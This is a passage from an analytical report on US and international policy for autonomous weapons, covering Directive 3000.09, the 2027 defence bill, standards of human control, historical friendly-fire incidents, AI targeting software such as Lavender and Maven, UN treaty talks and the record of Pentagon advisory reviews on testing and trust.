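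Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, argued against a rushed revision in a letter to Hegseth, saying it could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases (Gallego, 2026). Such an attack might lead a host country to withdraw permission for bases or flights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the US had fielded too quickly.

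An enemy could exploit this weakness at very little cost with lorries carrying pipes, and the political damage from one attack on civilians could be worth more to the enemy than many wasted drones. Gallego asked whether the department had studied this danger, how it would prevent friendly fire and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff to analyse harm to civilians.

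Gallego asked for answers by 26 June 2026. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

A defence official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributed a similar position to Directive 3000.09. The directive's text does not support such a broad claim, because it defines and permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego about a new version. He expected the military to insist on reliable weapons but also wanted Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

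The risk of a 90-day deadline depends on what officials change in the directive, since they could improve it in that time. Yearly reviews suit a technology that changes quickly, and faster decisions by senior officials need not reduce safety. But removing the tests against an adaptive enemy, or the retesting after changes to a weapon, would deprive those officials of evidence they need.

### The 2027 defence bill

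Congress has considered turning parts of the directive into law, which would make them harder for a defense secretary to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a set of rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would:

- write the existing senior review into law and add criteria for testing;
- require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
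- make systems keep records of target data and the logic behind each selection;
- set up a store of information on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee also wanted the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible. Its Republican majority accepted the rules, which largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. NOTUS points out that the draft does not explain in detail what human judgment would involve.

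The store of incident records may be the most useful addition. Records of near misses are especially valuable for weapons because testers can't foresee every enemy method. The records of target selection would help investigators determine whether a faulty network or a commander's poor decision caused an incident.

The draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, in the same year that the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The Senate committee also proposed a new command for robotic systems. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, the head of this command would be the main authority for their operational tests. That could speed up testing, but it would make the same organisation responsible for both using and evaluating the weapons.

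The Pentagon has a similar plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth proposed it in September 2026, and it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

In the House, a draft from the Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a section on updating the policy for autonomous systems. The House passed its version of the full defence bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text the two chambers had negotiated on 8 December, and The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) puts the bill's total at about $1.14 trillion.

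The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the House copy of the compromise, has sections on regional test centres, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, deputy directors for the operational test office and an alternative route for testing certain programmes. The Senate committee's rules on human supervision, target records and nuclear weapons come from its June draft. Negotiators were free to change or drop these rules, so they may not be in the compromise.

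## Human control over the use of force

Officials may approve a weapon years before anyone fires it, but the laws of war apply to every attack. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and take feasible precautions. Governments disagree about how closely a person must be involved in these decisions when a weapon chooses its own targets.

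### Four points at which a person can act

The imagined drone that searches an area for rocket launchers allows control at four points:

| Form of control | What the person needs to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | How often the drone mistakes other vehicles for launchers, and who else is likely to be in the area | Hours or days |
| Approving each target | What the drone has found, what surrounds it, and some evidence besides the drone's own identification | Seconds to minutes |
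| Supervising with a veto | What the drone is about to attack, and when it will be too late to stop it | Usually seconds |
| Reviewing afterwards | What the sensors recorded, why the software chose the target, and what the strike hit | Days to months |

A commander who knows a drone's error rate and the amount of civilian traffic can set a time limit to match an acceptable risk. Without those figures, the limit is a guess. For example, if the drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 2,000 for a launcher and 40 lorries an hour use the road, it has a 1 percent chance of wrongly attacking at least one in 30 minutes and a 15 percent chance in eight hours.

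A commander who approves each target individually can take account of later information but has little time to do so. In a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The commander's lawyer gets 30 of those seconds. The ally's intelligence staff spent 16 hours building the case, and the commander has met none of them. Even if the score is accurate, six in every 100 recommendations with that score are wrong, and the commander can't tell from the score which ones.

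The Cove suggests that the commander repeat back the model's name, its confidence and the source of its data, and that a second officer approve riskier strikes. A lawyer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The lawyer's question is the most useful of these checks, because repeating the model's confidence aloud doesn't test whether that confidence is justified.

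When the operator doesn't respond, a drone that needs approval holds fire, while a drone that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead. Suppose a drone is searching for launchers, its radio link works 60 percent of the time, and its operator rejects nine in ten of the wrong targets they see. Of 100 wrong targets, 60 reach the operator, who fails to reject six. A drone that needs approval attacks only those six, while one that attacks unless vetoed also attacks the 40 that never reached the operator, for a total of 46. But the drone that needs approval also fails to attack at least 40 of every 100 real launchers.

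Reviewing a strike afterwards cannot help the people it hit, but it can prevent a repeat. For each strike that AI recommends, The Cove calls for units to record the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data.

### The competing standards

The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan writes that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The best argument for this flexibility is that closer control does not always reduce mistakes. A missile that homes in on a chosen tank may be less likely to hit a nearby bus than one an operator steers over a poor video link. Human Rights Watch objects that the US directive on autonomous weapons does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

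Many states and campaigners call instead for "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, argues that control includes both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. For example, a commander might use careful judgement in sending out a drone in the morning but be unable to recall it when refugees reach the road an hour later. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic propose a treaty with three parts:

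- a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- rules to ensure that people keep meaningful control over all other autonomous weapons.

American officials have repeatedly objected to the word "control", and the Pentagon deleted several uses of it when it revised the directive in 2023. An official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgement". Tan considers both terms ambiguous, which seems right. It is unclear, for example, whether an operator with a stop button and 20 seconds to use it has meaningful control.

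Human Rights Watch also criticises a change to the directive's definition of an unintended engagement. The old text referred to force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new text refers to force "against" them. If a drone hit the right launcher but also destroyed a water main beside it, the new definition might not count that damage. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition.

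In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Under the proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. They would also have limits on time, area and number of attacks, and would need a supervisor able to intervene. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on elements for a binding treaty.

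The ICRC's approach has the advantage that a lawyer can check many of the limits before an attack. There is also good reason to treat people differently from tanks. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains legal protection at once, and recognising this may require interpreting behaviour that no test has covered. The main objection is that a permanent ban would also prohibit a future weapon that made these distinctions better than soldiers do.

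British and NATO wording is closer to the American version. The Cove reports that the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", although a related British document describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Cove notes that the same law applies under all three versions, which differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply.

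### Fast attacks and jammed links

Some weapons must fire too quickly for a person to approve each target. In a mass drone attack, the operator of the hypothetical base-defence gun would have an average of 1.5 seconds for each incoming drone. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for local defence against equipment may be legitimate, so the two sides are closer on such weapons than their slogans make them appear.

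Jammed links are harder to deal with because they also affect weapons that attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimates in *Defining Autonomy* that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A single strike drone can need three to six people, and most of these drones become useless if jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to their operators. An army that insists on a live link for every attack may therefore lose most of its drones' value when enemy jamming is heaviest.

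One compromise is for a person to choose the target before the link fails. Tan describes Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which operators used their screens to pick targets at Russian airfields, and the drones could continue the attack without a signal. This works best against parked aircraft, because a person's choice of a moving target soon goes out of date. In Tan's example, a swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered. If the swarm searches for individual tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking what the commander chose.

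### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar, thinking that an enemy radar was tracking the F-16.

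The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the sky. In the F/A-18 shooting, according to *Army of None* (2018) by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

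The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in a report of January 2005. It judged that the system had succeeded against eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably against the ninth. It also found three main shortcomings:

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be largely on its own.
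- Patriot's mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

The war involved about 41,000 allied flights and only nine missile engagements. If Patriot misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, and every flight passed within range, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. A crew that acted on every report would be wrong almost a third of the time. The same error rate would matter much less in a war with hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft.

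The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. A stop button alone would not have helped the Tornado's crew, because the people who could have used it believed they were under attack. Limits like the ICRC's might have helped if commanders had used them to restrict automatic fire where allied aircraft were flying. The American standard could have led to the same restriction, but only if someone had recognised that the automatic mode did not suit this war.

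### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain gave permission to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

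The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the expected attack and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the mistake. The displays also made it easier to make, because crew members had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

The captain had the authority to hold fire, trained staff to advise him and more time than the Patriot crew. Human approval therefore did not guarantee a correct decision, even with accurate data on board. A fully automatic system might not have done better. The airliner was heading towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings, so a simple rule for attacking threats might have selected it too.

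The Patriot crews relied on a wrong classification, while the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct data. Simply training crews to trust machines more or less would therefore have corrected one error and encouraged the other. Crews need a second source of information and enough time to compare it with the first.

### Experiments with AI targeting advice

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how easily advice from a robot changes people's minds about using lethal force. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then identified one of the images without its marking and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in most cases, even though the researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong. Their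 accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator more likely to rely too much on AI.

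Both studies mainly tested members of the public, who had no military training and faced no real consequences. Their error rates may not apply to a targeting cell with lawyers and several analysts. But professional crews made both kinds of error in 1988 and 2003. A military that relies on human approval should therefore run such tests on its own operators, including cases where the advice is wrong.

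### Software that selects targets for many weapons

Militaries increasingly use software that combines reports from many sensors, proposes targets and assigns weapons to them. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now analyses live video and helps units coordinate drones, of which Ukraine has about 400 types. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its own intelligence and targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme. The decision in effect put Maven at the centre of the Pentagon's plan to connect the armed services.

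CSIS argues that software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon system, even if a separate drone carries out the strike. Otherwise, the Pentagon's rules would cover the drone but not the software that makes the decision. CSIS favours faster adoption of autonomy, so it is not proposing the wider definition to slow adoption.

Lawyers could reach much the same result under the present directive, because it defines an operator as a person. If software chooses the target and sends a drone to attack it, no operator has selected the target. CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is too broad, because it could include a program that sorts satellite photographs.

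The opposing view is that if a person approves each target, the software is only giving advice. Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza shows how hard it can be to tell advice from a decision. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also reported that officers sometimes approved a target in 20 seconds, although about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. According to The Cove, the Israeli military described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

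At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine working years. A requirement for human approval therefore means little unless it also sets a minimum standard for checking. The Cove similarly argues that a military needs written procedures whichever account of Lavender is right.

The Cove also cites the researcher Peter Layton, who warns that AI gives more weight to what it can measure and steers people towards easier targets. A reviewer who sees only the names on the list cannot tell whom the software left out or what better evidence it did not use.

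### Russia's V2U

Tan reports that Russia deployed its V2U attack drone in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous. The drone can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, even when jamming blocks its radio.

CSIS is inconsistent about Russia's V2U drone. It writes that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone and that Russia has come closest, but later writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The evidence supports the more cautious statement. Investigators can examine a captured drone's computer and cameras to learn what it could do, but they may not be able to establish whether a person chose a particular target.

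A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without needing a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

Users can also control a weapon more closely than its design requires. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack. An inspector could not confirm that rule by examining only the drone, so a treaty based on human control would be difficult to enforce without records of how people used the weapon.

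### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over the use of Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

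According to The Cove, the government terminated Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February. On 26 March a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in the dispute, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's emergency request for a stay. Neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs.

CSIS argues that the military should own its targeting software so that a company's chief executive cannot decide how it fights. This would make supply more secure but would also remove an outside party able to refuse a use it considers unsafe. The Cove says militaries should consider a new legal review when the AI model behind a targeting tool changes. An approval based on one model's errors may not be valid for its replacement.

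### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. Decisions require consensus among its 128 parties. The parties adopted their most recent protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

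In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that the number of supporting countries later passed 70. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a good enough foundation for a treaty.

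On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. This total overstates support for a treaty because an instrument need not be binding. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries in favour of binding rules.

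The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

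Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties will not decide whether it should be binding until it has been drafted. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war govern these weapons, while most governments argued that those laws were not designed for automated targeting. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

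## What the advisory reviews recommended and what was done

Between 2012 and 2025, three American expert bodies published eight major reviews of autonomy and machine learning. The Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board advise the Pentagon. The National Academies, which published such studies under the name National Research Council until 2015, work for government agencies and private foundations. Their advice is not binding, and no sponsor seems to have published a point-by-point account of what it did in response to a review. Evidence of follow-up comes mainly from later reviews, new policies and Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits for Congress.

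### Proven functions that few used

The Pentagon wanted to know where it could use autonomy more aggressively and what was holding it back. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force concluded that the armed forces were neglecting functions that already worked. For example, only some types of drone had automatic take-off and landing, route planning, and an automatic return to base when the radio link fails.

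The task force blamed poor design, a lack of coordination between the services' research programmes, and the Pentagon's haste in sending drones to war. Troops often first learned to use a system in combat. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator drone crew member, while the Army took three for the same position. Commanders and operators also doubted that the systems would work as intended in every situation.

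The task force wanted the Pentagon to stop ranking systems by "levels of autonomy". It argued that such a scale focuses attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator share the work. A scale also implies that a system stays at one level for a whole mission. The imagined drone that searches for rocket launchers might operate at several levels at once, steering itself and suggesting where to search next while a person approves every attack. The division of work would change again if jamming cut the radio link.

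As a replacement, the Defense Science Board proposed a framework in which designers assign each mental task to a person or a computer. They would examine a design in three ways:

- They consider everyone the system affects, from the person operating one vehicle to the mission commander, because autonomy in one place creates a need for coordination elsewhere.
- They follow the mission from start to finish. Most automation at the time covered the routine middle part and gave little help when plans changed.
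- They state the trade-offs, which designers often make without noticing. A search pattern tuned to roads, for example, might find more launchers per hour but fail when the enemy moves into a forest.

The Pentagon does not appear to have made this framework a standard. Directive 3000.09, which followed four months later, classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. This fits the task force's thinking, but there is no public evidence that the review was the reason. Levels also remain in use elsewhere, as in EASA's scheme for AI applications, although EASA bases them on how people and machines divide the work.

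The board had called autonomy underused, and its next study, the best evidence of what followed, called progress slow. By 2016 the Pentagon had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of its fleet, but people still controlled the vast majority of its unmanned systems remotely.

The 2012 task force also found little planning for defense against enemy drones. It warned that small drones, launched covertly from the ground, could be hard to stop even where the United States controlled the air. By then, more than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones. Four years later, the board counted 90 countries operating drones and 30 with armed drones in service or development. In November 2026, the defense secretary was still trying to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

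### Trust as the main obstacle

In November 2014 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked the Defense Science Board for a second study, this time on the scientific, engineering and policy problems that limited the use of autonomy. The resulting *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) treats trust as the central problem. It distinguishes trust, which is what people believe about a machine, from trustworthiness, which requires the machine to perform its mission reliably and make clear when it is outside its limits. The aim is for operators' trust to match the machine's real abilities, because those who trust it too much miss its errors and those who trust it too little leave a useful system unused.

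The board listed reasons why this is difficult. A machine may sense and reason in ways no person would. It may not detect that conditions are outside those it was designed for, and it may leave no record that explains its actions. It may also have a different goal from that of its crew. In some airline accidents of the 1990s, the pilots were trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the flight computer was commanding a climb. The landing aid could cause the same conflict if its monitor ordered a climb while the pilot could see the runway and was trying to land.

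A machine that learns poses a further problem because its behaviour moves away from what testers checked. The Defense Science Board suggested giving operators the machine's training history, much as soldiers judge a colleague by rank and service record. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a network may fail on its first snow-covered runway even after landing safely at a hundred airports, while a pilot with that record will probably manage the next airport. Retraining can also remove an ability that the record lists.

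Much of the board's practical advice concerned testing. Software that learns has no fixed list of correct answers, because a better answer may emerge with experience. The board therefore wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life and to include enemy interference. Testers would run thousands of simulated cases, then check the extreme ones in the real world to confirm the simulator was accurate. The board suggested starting with software that plans supply deliveries, because an expert can judge a plan from the order and the available stock.

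It also recommended a method that the Navy's Aegis combat system already used, in which a second processor runs a new function alongside the working system. Operators can see what the function would do before anyone connects it. The landing aid's developer would similarly run the network in the background on ordinary flights.

The board thought the Pentagon's strong separation of developmental from operational tests conflicted with the best ways of developing software that learns. Combining the tests would give programmers faster feedback, but it could also let a programme's managers judge their own work, which the separation prevents. To get faster feedback without that risk, the Pentagon would need independent testers who stay with each weapon for years.

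### What became of the advice on testing

The 2012 task force reported that no unmanned autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before reaching the field, because commanders needed the systems urgently. It recommended research into new test methods, as did the 2016 study.

The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems* (2018). The study mainly urged the Pentagon to release software in small, frequent updates, as commercial companies do. The last of its seven recommendations called for research on machine learning, focused on efficient testing, cybersecurity, and independent verification and validation (checks by people other than the developer). It also called for a shared store of data from machine-learning systems in use and a guide to building and checking them.

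Frequent updates make testing harder. If programmers released a new version of the search drone's software every two weeks, its 30-day trial would be less than half finished when a new version replaced the one being tested. The Pentagon can have both fast updates and meaningful tests only if it does most of the testing in simulation, or if each update leaves safety-critical functions unchanged.

In 2023 the National Academies published *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, a study the Air Force had requested. It found that the service still had no standard, repeatable process for testing such systems, and recommended putting a senior officer or civilian executive in charge of the problem. It was the fourth review in 11 years to recommend better test methods. This suggests that the earlier advice had not solved the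 problem, though the technology had also changed a great deal.

The Pentagon acted on some of this advice. A research group published an investment strategy for testing autonomous systems in 2015, and the research agency DARPA began a programme called Assured Autonomy in 2017, before the 2018 study appeared. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an adaptive enemy and retesting after significant changes. In December 2024 the operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, eight years after the board had asked that office for a new approach.

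The office then lost about half its staff in 2025. Officials quoted in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* said the loss of expertise made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also reported that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

Many new weapons now follow a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programmes. These figures cover weapons of every kind, and the armed services may still test a weapon that the office does not oversee. But this resembles the practice the board criticised in 2012, when new systems skipped formal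 tests because they were urgently needed.

Outsiders will also find it harder to follow what happens next. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed all its public reports, including the annual ones, from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked the defense secretary to explain.

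There is little sign that the shared data store recommended in the 2018 study was built. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a store of records on failures and near misses of autonomous weapons, which suggests that its members did not think an adequate one existed.

### Principles and the staff to apply them

In 2018 Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, whose members came largely from technology companies and universities, to propose ethical principles for military AI. After 15 months of work, the board recommended five in October 2019:

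- Responsible: people use appropriate judgement and remain answerable for AI systems.
- Equitable: the department avoids unintended bias that could harm people.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and testing covers that use throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

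The defense secretary adopted all five principles in February 2020 with minor wording changes. No other recommendation from the eight reviews has such a clear record of adoption. The principles are so general that almost nobody in the department had to change what they were doing to accept them. The "reliable" principle, for example, requires a defined use and testing, but no specific amount of testing.

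In 2022, the Pentagon published a plan with 64 efforts to put responsible AI into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a GAO audit of that plan. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete. The division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other tasks, such as guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter.

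The division belongs to the office of the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that the deputy secretary placed the office under the research and engineering chief in August 2025 to speed up AI adoption. The move might bring the office closer to the laboratories that study testing, but it also puts another official between the office and the deputy secretary.

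All three Defense Science Board studies raised the shortage of expertise. The 2012 task force wanted career paths that would keep software and AI specialists in government. The 2016 study called for a workforce that understood autonomy, and the 2018 study set a target of at least 500 software acquisition experts a year from fiscal 2019. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Without that information, the Pentagon could not show how much it had reduced the shortage.

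### The 2014 agenda for civil aviation

NASA's aeronautics directorate requested the National Research Council's 2014 study, *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation*, and wanted a research agenda for the whole country, not just for NASA (Lauber, 2015, *Testimony of Dr. John K. Lauber*). Lauber, who co-chaired the committee, told Congress that new autonomous functions would be acceptable only if they preserved or improved the very high safety of air travel.

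The National Research Council identified 14 barriers. Eight were technical, including limited radio bandwidth, cyberattack, and the risk that a fault in one part of a more connected system would spread to the rest. Four concerned regulation, and the other two were legal and social. One regulatory barrier was that many safety standards protect the people on board, but the danger from an unmanned aircraft is to people on the ground and in other aircraft.

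The committee considered four barriers particularly hard: the certification process, verification and validation, decisions by adaptive or nondeterministic systems, and trust in those systems. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to the same input, so a test result may not predict how the system will respond next time.

It then proposed eight research projects and ranked four of them as the most urgent and most difficult:

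| Urgent project | Why it is difficult | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits on adaptive systems | The response to the same input can change over time | EASA's first applications and the draft industry standard exclude learning in service; the FAA leaves it to research |
| Operating without continuous human oversight | Software must avoid other aircraft and handle failures by itself | An FAA rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight was due in December |
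| Modelling and simulation | Someone must show that a simulator is accurate enough | Developers rely on simulation heavily, but how far to trust it is unsettled |
| Verification, validation and certification | Existing methods were too limited for advanced systems | ED-324, the standard for networks trained before installation, is still a draft |

The other four projects dealt with open-source software and consumer electronics, the changing roles of people, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and public trust. Lauber mentioned an "electronic co-pilot" that could help pilots who fly alone. Garmin Autoland now does part of that job in an emergency.

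Regulators have so far accepted only networks that developers freeze before installation. The 2014 research question of how to set limits on a system that keeps learning therefore remains open after 12 years.

No public audit seems to have tracked the eight projects as a group. This is partly because NASA's request excluded organisational recommendations, so the committee could not assign projects to agencies or name a coordinator. Lauber told Congress that the FAA, the Pentagon, universities and industry all had roles and that active coordination was still needed. Much of the later progress matches the agenda, but companies and regulators had their own reasons to pursue that work, so nobody can say how much the study contributed.

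Lauber also warned that early enthusiasts for a new technology tend to exaggerate its benefits and underestimate its costs and side effects. The camera-based landing aid would be a fair test of this warning, because its flight trials are easy to arrange and look impressive, while evidence for an error rate of one in a billion landings is hard to produce and does not look impressive.

### People and AI as a team

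*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report sponsored by the Air Force Research Laboratory, examined how people and AI could work together in complex military operations. The committee expected that for the foreseeable future AI would still be unable to handle many complex and unfamiliar situations alone. People would therefore have to understand and predict the AI system, know when to rely on it, and take control in time.

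The committee proposed a long research programme on displays, trust, training and measuring team performance. It did not assume that a person and a machine would be safe together, which is consistent with the experiments on pilots and volunteers who monitor automation. No one seems to have published an audit of how much of this research, or of the 2014 agenda, has been completed. EASA and the FAA still disagree about whether to describe AI as part of a team.

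### The gap between accuracy and safety

The most recent of the eight reviews is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The National Academies conducted it with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on the wider risks of AI. The committee considered only physical harm from systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, and left security and the role of people to other studies.

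Its central comparison is between the error rate of image-recognition programs and the rate that safety-critical systems need. The National Academies report that the best program misidentified 3 percent of the pictures in a standard test called ImageNet, while a safety-critical system commonly needs an error rate of one in a billion, which is 30 million times lower.

This comparison is rough. The figure comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet, and it counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. With a single guess, the network was right about 84 percent of the time. But the test has 1,000 categories, many of them hard to tell apart, while the landing aid has to find only one kind of object. The units also differ, since the 3 percent is per picture and aviation's limit is per hour of flight or per landing. None of these corrections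 comes close to a factor of 30 million, so the committee is still right that better machine learning alone will not close the gap and that the rest of the system has to help.

One of its suggestions is to add sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), that work when a camera fails. Suppose that each sensor is wrong 3 percent of the time and that the system fails only if all of them are wrong together. With three independent sensors, the failure rate is

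0.03³ = 0.000027,

or about one in 37,000. It would take six to get below one in a billion. If heavy rain misled all six at once on one occasion in a million, the failure rate could not fall below one in a million, however many sensors the designers added.

The committee also wants researchers to give machine-learning components four qualities that developers rarely measure today. Applied to the landing aid, they are:

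- The network reports how uncertain it is about each picture, and a report of low uncertainty is dependable.
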